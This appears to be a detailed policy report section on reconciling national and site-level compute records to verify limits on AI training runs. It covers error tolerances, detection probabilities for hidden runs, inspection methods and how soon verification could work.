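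*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that cloud companies report each large customer's total compute in FLOP twice a year, after checking it against the hours they billed. A company that can't measure utilisation could assume a default value. The billed hours are more useful for reconciliation, so it would be better to report both figures.

Everyone also has to count hours in the same way. Here a chip counts as in use whenever its operator has assigned it to a user, even if it is waiting for data. If a site counted all the hours a developer had reserved, and the developer counted only the hours when its programs ran, their figures would differ even though both reported honestly.

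A real country has many kinds of chip and would need a separate account for each. In the German power-station figures, surpluses for some fuels partly hid shortfalls for others, and the same could happen if different kinds of chip were counted together.

### From the national stock to the reporting sites

The reporting sites account for 7.60 billion of the national 8.76 billion chip-hours, a coverage rate of 87%. This leaves 1.16 billion for everything else.

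An inventory compiler using Equation 2.3 would assign the whole remainder to sites that don't report. This works well for completing a total, but it can't reveal that anything is missing, because the small sites would simply absorb any error. Officials therefore need a separate estimate for them. They might survey one small buyer in ten. If those buyers have 10,270 chips between them, the estimate for all small sites is:

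10,270 × 10 × 8,760 hours = 0.90 billion chip-hours

These sites are the equivalent of the small German ceramics works that fall outside the emissions trading system. The survey would be difficult. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a few large distributors sell chips through a network of small resellers scattered around the world, so nobody is likely to have a full list of small buyers.

The remaining 0.26 billion chip-hours, or 3% of the national total, is the unexplained difference. It equals about 30,000 chips available all year.

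An emissions official would probably check stocks first, because chips in a warehouse, like a trader's unburned coal, appear in the supply figures but not in any site's report. If 100,000 of the country's chips were new and each waited three months for installation, the wait would account for 0.22 billion chip-hours, most of the gap. The national office may also have missed some exports or counted broken chips. A more worrying possibility is that a large site never reported.

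*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, relies on the same comparison. It would require countries to report their large clusters, and would use supply-chain records to check that the reports were complete. It argues that even a secret government project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels.

### The table of sites and users

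The next step is to divide the reporting sites' 7.60 billion chip-hours among users. Suppose there are three such sites, called North, South and East:

| Billion chip-hours | Developer A | Developer B | Other customers | Idle | Site total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 3.50 |
| South | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| East | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
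| **Total from site logs** | **3.00** | **2.00** | **0.30** | **2.30** | **7.60** |
| Declared by user | 3.00 | 1.90 | – | – | – |
| Difference | 0.00 | 0.10 | – | – | – |

Each row must add up to the hours that the site's chips were available. An inspector can check this total by counting chips, since 3.50 billion chip-hours at North implies about 400,000 chips. Each developer's column must add up to its declaration. Each entry in the table therefore has to fit two totals from different sources. If an operator moves hours from A's column to B's, the row still adds up, but the two columns no longer match the developers' declarations.

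The columns also help with customers who spread their work over many sites. Avellar and Grunewald suggest obtaining a total for each customer through a platform where cloud companies share customer information, similar to the platforms banks use against fraud.

The agreement is weaker than it looks in two of the columns, because their figures come only from the sites' own records and nothing confirms them. These are the 0.30 billion for the other customers, who are too small to file declarations, and the 2.30 billion idle hours, which are more than B used all year.

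Electricity meters offer some help with the idle hours. Suppose a chip and its share of the surrounding equipment draw 1.4 kW when in use and 0.4 kW when idle:

5.30 billion × 1.4 kW + 2.30 billion × 0.4 kW = 8.34 billion kWh

If the meters show 8.84 billion kWh, the extra 0.5 billion kWh would match 0.5 billion chip-hours that were declared idle but were really in use, because each adds 1 kWh. But the reading would be the same if the declared work drew 1.49 kW per chip instead of 1.4, so officials would need to know the normal power draw precisely.

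*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more direct method. A secure processor attached to the chips would issue a receipt for each piece of work and could confirm that a chip was idle or switched off. The receipts would have to add up to the data centre's full capacity. This hardware still needs years of development.

The declarations have to cover everything a developer did on chips in the country, including experiments and serving customers. If A declared only the work that counts as training under the European Commission's rule, its column would show a large gap every year. A second breakdown, by purpose, can separate training from the rest. Officials should trust that breakdown less than the total. Eggleston and colleagues warn that when the tax on a fuel depends on its use, companies may over-report the use with the lower tax. A limit on training would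 similarly encourage developers to report some training as other work.

### Entering each run once

Sites and developers need to use the same reference number for each large training run, because a run can cross several kinds of boundary.

A's largest run used 0.40 billion chip-hours at North and 0.25 billion at South. Each site enters only its own hours, and A declares the total, 0.65 billion, under the run's number. If both sites entered the whole run, their entries would add up to 1.30 billion.

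B's run accounts for the missing 0.10 billion chip-hours. B started it at East on 1 December with about 134,000 chips and finished in March, using 0.10 billion chip-hours before the end of the year and 0.25 billion after. The site recorded the December hours in December, but B lists each run in the year it finishes. Inventory compilers have this problem when a company reports by financial year, and under IPCC guidance they convert the data to calendar years. Here officials would raise B's figure to 2.00 billion.

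They could also test the explanation a year later. If B keeps its method, its next declaration will include all 0.35 billion chip-hours of the run, while the site's log for that year will include only 0.25 billion. The gap should therefore reappear in the opposite direction, and if it doesn't, the run was not the cause.

Officials can't enforce a limit on single runs with the yearly account alone, because a developer could spread a run across New Year and stay below the limit in both years. They would need a separate register that records the run's full 0.35 billion in one entry.

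If A and B train a model jointly, they have to agree on who declares the hours or how to divide them. If the joint run uses 0.20 billion chip-hours and both companies declare all of them, the declarations will exceed the logs by 0.20 billion. Splitting the hours equally removes the excess, but the register must still show one run of 0.20 billion instead of two of 0.10 billion. The jointly owned power plants in Flanders needed a similar agreement about where they belonged.

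Resellers cause a different error. If B rents chips from a company that rented them from North, the site's operator may know only the reseller's name. The hours then appear under "other customers" in the logs and under B in the declarations, so one column has a surplus and another has an equal shortfall. Croatia's lime emissions produced the same pattern, and both errors can be fixed by finding the matching amounts and moving one of them.

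### How large a gap matters

Two honest counts of a country's computing will rarely match exactly, so officials need to decide in advance which gaps to investigate. Nuclear inspectors make a useful distinction when they compare the material a plant should have, according to its books, with what is actually there. According to a glossary entry published by the US Department of Energy, the difference should be zero where a plant handles separate items, and anything else suggests a problem such as an accounting mistake. Where a plant handles material in bulk, inspectors expect some difference and judge it against measurement uncertainty.

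Chips are items that can be counted individually, so if a site lists 400,000 chips, an inspector should find 400,000. The national total of chip-hours is more like a measure of bulk material, because it depends on surveys, delivery dates and assumptions about when chips broke down.

Suppose that the count from the stock of chips (8.76 billion) and the count from the sites and the survey (8.50 billion) each have a standard error, or typical chance error, of 2%. That is about 0.175 billion chip-hours each. A University of Reading note on combining errors gives the rule for the difference between two independent measurements, which is to square the errors, add them and take the square root:

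√(0.175² + 0.175²) = 0.25 billion chip-hours

The gap of 0.26 billion chip-hours is only about one standard error. Two counts reported honestly would differ by at least that much in roughly three years out of ten, so the gap is not proof of misreporting. A common rule is to investigate gaps above two standard errors, which here means 0.50 billion chip-hours. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one year in twenty. That threshold is generous, since it equals 57,000 chips available all year.

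The result depends on whether the 2% is a standard error or a 95% confidence interval, which is how emissions inventories state uncertainty, according to training material from the UNFCCC (2025). If it were a 95% interval, each standard error would be about half as large, the standard error of the difference would be 0.13 billion, and the same gap of 0.26 billion would be worth investigating.

The tolerance also depends on whether the errors in the two counts are independent. If both counts rely partly on one chipmaker's records, some of their errors will cancel out when one count is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.25 to 0.175 billion. Officials should then use a narrower tolerance, although comparing the counts won't reveal the error they share.

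Working out where the uncertainty comes from shows what to improve. Suppose the reporting sites' 7.60 billion has an error of 1%, or 0.076 billion, and the survey's 0.90 billion has an error of 15%, or 0.135 billion. Together they give:

√(0.076² + 0.135²) = 0.155 billion chip-hours, or 1.8% of 8.50 billion

The small sites have about a tenth of the chip-hours but contribute three-quarters of the squared error. Surveying more small buyers would therefore narrow the tolerance much more than installing better meters at North.

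A gap that recurs every year is more suspicious than one that appears once. An average gap of 0.26 billion over four years would be about two standard errors if the errors were independent from year to year, but they probably aren't, because a mistake in the estimated stock of chips carries over. Counting the chips at a sample of sites would settle the matter faster than waiting for more years of data.

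When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification and then investigate particular sites or companies. If that fails, inspectors could demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of some chips. Partial penalties could also deter a country from committing many small violations that are each too ambiguous to punish. Baker and colleagues would set the threshold for each check below the overall threshold, for example at half of it, because small violations at a known site and a hidden site can add up to a large one.

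### Converting the hours to FLOP

Once the hours agree, officials can convert them. If A's chips have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and ran at 40% utilisation, its largest run comes to:

0.65 billion × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.40 = 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose the limit is 10^27 FLOP per run, set high to suit a country with a million chips. A's run is just below it, but at 60% utilisation the run would come to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP and exceed the limit. The reconciliation has made the hours more certain, but it has not reduced the uncertainty about utilisation.

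The developer's own calculation can help. Suppose A declares 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP, based on its model's size and training data. The chips could have performed 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 0.65 billion chip-hours at full speed, so the declaration implies 36% utilisation, which is plausible. This repeats the concordance check with the hours taken from the sites' logs instead of from A. The check is weaker if A owns the sites.

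Baker and colleagues describe a stricter test. The auditor assumes the chips ran about as efficiently as anyone could run them, and accepts only the hours the declared work would have needed at that speed. At 50% utilisation, 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP needs 0.47 billion chip-hours, so A would have to explain the other 0.18 billion. This stops a developer from disguising extra work by claiming its chips were slow, but an honest developer with inefficient software also fails. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilisation that is achievable in practice and helping developers to reach it.

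*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the aim of compute accounting as showing that too few operations, or chip-hours, remain unverified to allow a violation. A run of 10^27 FLOP at 60% utilisation needs 0.46 billion chip-hours. It wouldn't fit into the unexplained 0.26 billion, if that figure is right, but would easily fit into the 2.30 billion that the sites recorded as idle. In this country, checking the idle chips should therefore come before further work on the unexplained difference.

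### Who would hold the data

No single organisation has all the records. One possible division is:

| Record | Who has it | Who would collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made and sold | Chipmakers and distributors | Statistical office |
| Imports and exports | Customs | Statistical office |
| Chips at small sites | Small buyers | Statistical office, by survey |
| Chips on site, hours in use and idle | Data-centre operators | AI regulator |
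| Hours per customer | Cloud companies | AI regulator |
| Training runs and their FLOP | Developers | AI regulator |
| Electricity delivered | Grid companies | Independent auditor |

The statistical office should calculate the 8.76 and 0.90 billion before it sees the regulator's 7.60 billion. Otherwise somebody may be tempted to adjust the survey until the gap disappears. But the two offices need to agree beforehand on chip models, reporting periods and the definition of a chip-hour, much as the IPCC recommends for emissions data.

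*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international version of the first row, in which chip manufacturers would report their production and sales to a central registry. Inspectors would check the entries against factory output logs, shipping documents, and purchase records from large cloud companies.

Existing government records wouldn't be enough to reconcile the counts. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the US export agency, BIS, knows how many chips companies have shipped to a customer in total, but generally not how many are at a site today. Only certain approved data centres have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, Avellar and Grunewald would have accredited private auditors do much of the checking, but the system for this doesn't exist yet.

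Those auditors should read the labels and also test whether a sample of the machines works, because labels can be copied. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server company Super Micro of smuggling chips to China. The men allegedly prepared for an inspection by setting up fake servers with copied serial-number stickers in place of the ones they had shipped.

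Some of the records will be in other countries, where a regulator can't demand them. For the EU, Erben and colleagues raise the possibility of developers voluntarily asking their cloud companies for usage data and submitting it as proof of compliance. That would help honest developers resolve a discrepancy between the counts, but a developer with something to hide wouldn't take part.

Finally, someone has to record the cause of every difference. Eggleston and colleagues ask inventory compilers to document how plant data differ from national data. In the example, this would take one line for B's run and another for the new chips in storage, if they turn out to be the explanation. Without such a record, a difference can go unexplained, as with Croatia's nitric acid figure.

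### Protecting secrets

The reconciliation needs names, places and hours, not code, training data or model parameters. But A could learn a good deal about B's plans from the hours, and ordinary totals don't always prevent this.

If the government published a combined figure of 5.00 billion chip-hours for the two developers, A could subtract its own use to find B's exactly, as a plant's owner could in an industry with only two plants. Including the other customers would hardly help, because A could still work out from the total of 5.30 billion that B used at most 2.30 billion, close to the true 2.00 billion. If the government published only the 7.60 billion chip-hours available at all reporting sites, A would learn only that B used at most 4.60 billion.

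Inventory compilers use the same method. Eggleston and colleagues give the example of a country that has only one oil refinery and obscures the refinery's emissions by reporting them with those of other sources in broader categories. They advise combining as little as possible, because every merged row makes the inventory harder for outsiders to check.

Reviewers can see data withheld from the public if they agree not to share it. Under its standard agreement in 2013, the UK government promised companies that supplied emissions inventory data not to disclose figures marked as confidential without their consent. The agreement made an exception for UN-nominated reviewers who had signed agreements not to share the figures. For compute accounts, foreign inspectors could see the full table of sites and users on similar terms.

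Checking what a particular run did is more sensitive, since it may require the developer's code and model. Baker and colleagues suggest running the inspectors' tests on the developer's files in a computing cluster that both parties have secured, and releasing only a short answer, such as whether the run complied. They caution that many of the technologies for this kind of verification still have to be built or properly tested.

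## What matching records can miss when a training run is hidden

The example country ended its year with 0.26 billion unexplained chip-hours, 3% of its total. In an emissions account, a gap that small does little harm. If the inventory is 3% too low, the country's contribution to warming is 3% larger than reported, and compilers can correct the figure later. A limit on training compute is harder to satisfy because it applies to each run. The missing 3% could be many small errors that break no rule, or it could be one very large model. At the speeds assumed in the example, it converts to:

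0.26 billion × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.40 = 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP

That is enough for three training runs of 10^26 FLOP and is 37 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The most likely explanation is still new chips waiting in a warehouse, but the account alone can't confirm that.

### How large a run the account would miss

The difference between the country's two counts had a standard error of 0.25 billion chip-hours, and officials investigated gaps above 0.50 billion. Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve, and that a hidden run uses chips that appear in the national stock but in no site's report. The chance that the yearly comparison flags the run is then:

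| Hidden run | Chip-hours, millions | Share of national total | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 2% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 | 0.08% | 2% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 694 | 8% | 78% |

The comparison would usually catch a run of 10^27 FLOP and almost always miss one of 10^26. Catching the smaller run as often would require cutting the standard error of each count from 2% to 0.2%. Baker and colleagues point out that a limit is generally easier to verify when it is large relative to total AI computing, because a small share can fall within the margin of error.

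Separate accounts for each site are more sensitive than a national total. A run of 69 million chip-hours is 0.8% of the country's total but 4.3% of the hours available at East, the smallest of the country's three reporting sites. An inspector there can also count the chips exactly. Neither site accounts nor inspections help if the run takes place in a building that isn't on any list.

The problem also grows over time. Suppose the country's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year (an invented figure). After two years, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 1.1 × 10^25, and its share of the national total would fall from 0.8% to 0.014%. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could hold back a given ability forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models while society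 prepares defences against what those models can do.

The 0.26 billion isn't even the most that could be hidden. Only the 5.00 billion chip-hours of the two large developers appear in two separate records. That leaves:

8.76 − 5.00 = 3.76 billion chip-hours

The unexplained hours, the estimate for small sites, other customers' hours and the hours that sites recorded as idle would together be enough for 54 runs of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Nearly all of these hours may have involved no hidden training, but officials would have to inspect chips or read independent meters to show it.

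A yearly account may also reveal a hidden run too late. The unexplained hours equal about 30,000 chips available all year, enough to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 96 days. EU countries compare their emissions counts more than a year after the emissions occurred. That delay is acceptable for CO2, but by the time a compute account with the same delay showed a gap, the developer might have been using the model for a year. Checks can be more frequent, but Baker and colleagues expect the cost to rise roughly in proportion, so monthly checks would cost about 12 times as much as yearly ones.

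### What a false figure is worth

Power companies have a reason to cheat too, so it would be unfair to compare honest plants with dishonest AI developers. Suppose an allowance costs €80. A plant that leaves 100,000 tonnes out of its report saves €8 million. If the authority finds out, the plant must buy the missing allowances after all and pay a penalty of, say, €100 a tonne. On money alone, cheating pays only if the chance of being caught is below:

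80 / (80 + 100) = 44%

The EU's emissions trading directive sets a penalty of €100 a tonne, which rises with inflation, for operators that surrender fewer allowances than their verified emissions require. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that this penalty doesn't apply when an authority discovers after the deadline that a verified report was too low. Each country sets its own penalty for that. Danish and British inventory compilers have also found errors in figures that verifiers had already approved.

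For a plant, the gain from cheating rises steadily with each hidden tonne. A developer might gain very little from hiding most of its computing and a great deal from hiding one run. Suppose a forbidden model would earn €10 billion, and the developer has a turnover of €50 billion. The EU's AI Act doesn't forbid large runs, but a fine at its maximum rate of 3% would be €1.5 billion. If a developer that is caught also loses the model and everything it earned, cheating pays whenever the chance of being caught is below:

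10 / (10 + 1.5) = 87%

If the developer could keep the earnings, the fine wouldn't deter it even if the authority caught it every time. A compute limit therefore needs either much better detection or much harsher consequences than emissions trading does.

Governments can't fine one another in this way. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and a matching breach of the agreement among the possible responses, but note that these hurt both sides and so work best if nobody has to use them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford study, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect governments to demand high certainty about AI because of its possible military value. They contrast this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

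Honest countries gain from being checked. Harack and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does best by cheating while the other cooperates. When the game is repeated, cooperation can last if each player can detect the other's cheating and respond. Fast detection helps because it shortens the time in which a cheat can profit. Each country then has a reason to open its own records to inspection, because its rival won't keep to a limit without being able to see that the country is keeping to it too.

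### The three things an inspector has to establish

Baker and colleagues divide verification into parts, so that if every part succeeds, no large violation can remain. They adapted the idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors ask whether a country's nuclear declarations are correct and whether they are complete. For a compute limit, inspectors would have to establish that:

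1. developers describe their declared runs accurately, and those runs comply with the limit;
2. known data centres do no large amount of undeclared work;
3. nobody has a large data centre, or an equivalent collection of scattered chips, that is missing from the records.

Reconciliation helps with all three, but to very different degrees:

| What to establish | What reconciliation contributes | What else inspectors need |
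|---|---|---|
| Declared runs are accurate | Shows whether the declared hours match the site's log | Repeating samples of the training |
| Known sites do no large undeclared work | Shows whether declared uses account for the hours in use | Meters, network taps and visits, especially to check idle chips |
| No large site is hidden | Shows whether chips are missing from the national stock | Chip tracking, inspections, staff reports and intelligence |

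For declared runs, matching hours show that the chips were busy for as long as the developer claims, but not what they were doing. Ansari describes a proposed test in which the developer regularly saves a copy of the model during training and records which data it used next. An inspector then picks a segment of the run, repeats it from one saved copy and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy.

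The inspector needn't repeat much of the run. Suppose developer A's largest run, 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, is divided into 100,000 equal segments, and A has described 5% of them falsely. If repeating a false segment always exposes it, 60 random segments would include at least one with a probability of 95%:

1 − 0.95^60 = 95%

Those 60 segments need about 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 chips could perform in 16 days. The assumption that a false segment always fails is optimistic. Baker and colleagues say the test needs further safeguards against faked results, and Ansari notes that nobody has yet proved the existing versions secure.

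Reconciliation is most useful for undeclared work at known sites, but even there the result is no better than the evidence about idle chips.

Hidden sites are the hardest to account for. A chip balance may show that 30,000 chips are missing, but not where they are. It can also miss chips that never entered the supply records. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of secret chip production, but add that the money and skilled people a country puts into its known factories aren't available for secret ones. Other governments could therefore roughly estimate how much secret production is possible.

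*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas a secret site may be hard to recognise, and developers may increasingly be able to train one model across many small sites. Inspectors would first locate existing chips, then use visits and security cameras to check that they stay in place. These checks would make the yearly chip balance closer to a continuous record.

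Anyone planning a violation would probably choose the method least likely to be detected. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a false declaration, an 80% chance of catching undeclared work at a known site and a 20% chance of finding a hidden site. A determined cheat would then have roughly a 20% chance of being caught, and better meters at known sites would hardly change that. In the example country, if the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the yearly chip balance would add almost nothing to the search for hidden sites, so almost all the assurance would have to come from inspections, chip tracking, staff and intelligence.

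### What staff and intelligence agencies could add

A large training run needs many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the paper on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the paper on Google's Gemini. Construction workers, suppliers and maintenance staff may also notice a data centre that isn't supposed to exist.

Baker and colleagues suggest a formal programme in which employees regularly meet inspectors in person and can privately check whether their employer's declarations match what they know. To discourage false accusations, the programme could pay rewards only for reports that inspectors had independently confirmed. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies.

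The chance that someone reports a hidden training run depends on how many people know about it. If 100 people know about a violation, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 33%. The real chances could be much lower, because the organisers would choose people they trust. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce how many staff AI development needs, which would weaken this check as models become more powerful.

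Intelligence agencies can look for a hidden training run without the other country's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies instead of through its own work. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal its source, and other countries then have to decide whether to believe it. An agency could at least use a gap in a compute account to work out how many chips to look for, and inspectors could use a tip from an agency to decide which row of the account to examine first.

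### Records from people on the same side

Several matching records are weak evidence if they all come from one source, as the emissions counts often do. In a compute account, that source could be the manufacturer's data sheet, which gives the chip's peak speed. If the stated speed is a fifth too low, every conversion from chip-hours to FLOP is too, and a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP appears as 9.6 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues consider that a manufacturer might help a developer from the same country. They would have inspectors estimate the speed themselves, by comparing the chip with a known one or examining its internal layout.

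They propose six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They believe each could eventually support every part of the scheme on its own. A dishonest country would then have to defeat all six, rather than falsify one ledger that everyone copies.

A government may also side with its own companies. In the EU's emissions system, the authority can correct an operator's report, and the European Commission and foreign experts see the national results. But under a treaty limiting AI, the government might itself want the forbidden model. Baker and colleagues note that ordinary security methods usually depend on a trusted party, such as the chip designer or the cloud company, but a government could persuade all of these parties to cooperate against foreign inspectors. Harack and colleagues cite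 the Soviet Union's attempt to hide the Chernobyl accident as a reason not to rely on governments to report even very serious events.

A country that imports its chips can't easily change the exporter's sales records or another country's customs data. It has much more control over records of chips it makes and uses at home, so foreign inspectors would need the most access there. The treaty could also require each government to report violations on its own territory. If a government failed to report a large one, Baker and colleagues would treat that as a sign that it was involved.

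Countries may trust inspectors from an international body more than a rival's officials, but such a body takes longer to set up and has no spies or satellites of its own. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to interview staff.

### Secrets that inspection could expose

Closer inspections may reveal more secrets. Harack and colleagues give two cases in which this risk damaged verification. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because it feared that foreign powers could use what they learned about its security services. The Biological Weapons Convention lacks a verification protocol partly because effective checks would have exposed the civilian biotechnology industry's trade secrets. An AI inspection might reveal a valuable model, or the location of chips that an army depends on.

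The conflict is most serious when inspectors want to know what a run did. Harack and colleagues propose that the data centre take fingerprints of the data and programs its chips use, so that inspectors could later spot an altered file. Network taps could do the same with messages. The files themselves would go only to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and secured together, similar to the shared cluster Baker and colleagues suggest.

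Parts of this already exist. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined, using security features built into current chips. But Baker and colleagues expect those features to be vulnerable to hacking, and a foreign government would be a far more capable attacker than most.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, countries can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access, such as letting them walk through a data centre and count its chips. A government that wants a treaty soon would therefore have to accept more intrusive visits than one that can wait for better technology.

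### How soon the checks could work

Four recent studies judge what is possible:

| Study | Available at once or soon | Still to be developed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Secure chip features, network taps, sensors | No overall estimate |
| Harack and colleagues | Some security features in existing chips | A full system for checking computing in data centres | Five years of serious effort should be enough |
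| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Physical inspections | Most other methods | Years; under two to design and test one add-on processor |
| Ansari | Inspections, billing records, rough power monitoring | Meters built into chips, proof of how a model was trained | 6 to more than 8 years |

The studies agree that people can already visit data centres, count chips and read bills, but that nobody can yet confirm in detail what another country's chips have computed. Harack and colleagues say most directly that if countries agreed on rules for data-centre computing today, they couldn't verify compliance.

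The timing estimates differ partly because they assume different equipment. Ansari estimates that developing new chips with built-in meters and replacing enough old chips would take about five and a half to eight years in total. Harack and colleagues also expect new chip features to take several years, but they are more optimistic overall because their plan relies on features that some chips already have, or on separate devices that engineers could add to existing data centres. They write that these devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install.

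Several months seems too short for a whole country. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise measurements could require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. Installing one per server rack would require far fewer but give less precise results. Harack and colleagues say the difficulty, cost and timing of their network-based plan remain uncertain. A few months may be enough for a first working device, but mass production and testing against a hostile government would surely take longer.

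The studies also differ on the security features in existing chips. Harack and colleagues think countries could quickly start using these features for an important share of AI computing. Ansari thinks they are suitable mainly for checks on a single chip, because the versions described in the literature didn't yet work across the many chips of a large training run. Nvidia had indicated that it would add this capability.

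Inspections also have limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says they could begin immediately. Ansari agrees that the method is ready, but adds that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with tests for active deception, aren't feasible yet.

Ansari's longer timetable matters because governments can require new features most easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this advantage could fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. If development had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, chips with built-in meters would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034, which might be too late in the pessimistic case. These dates are rough, and Ansari's ratings come from one author's reading of the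 literature instead of a survey of engineers.

Harack and colleagues make the more hopeful estimate, but their five years begin with the start of a serious effort, so they are not forecasting that the checks will exist by 2030. Baker and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025 and found that most of the technical problems on their list were receiving little or no work.
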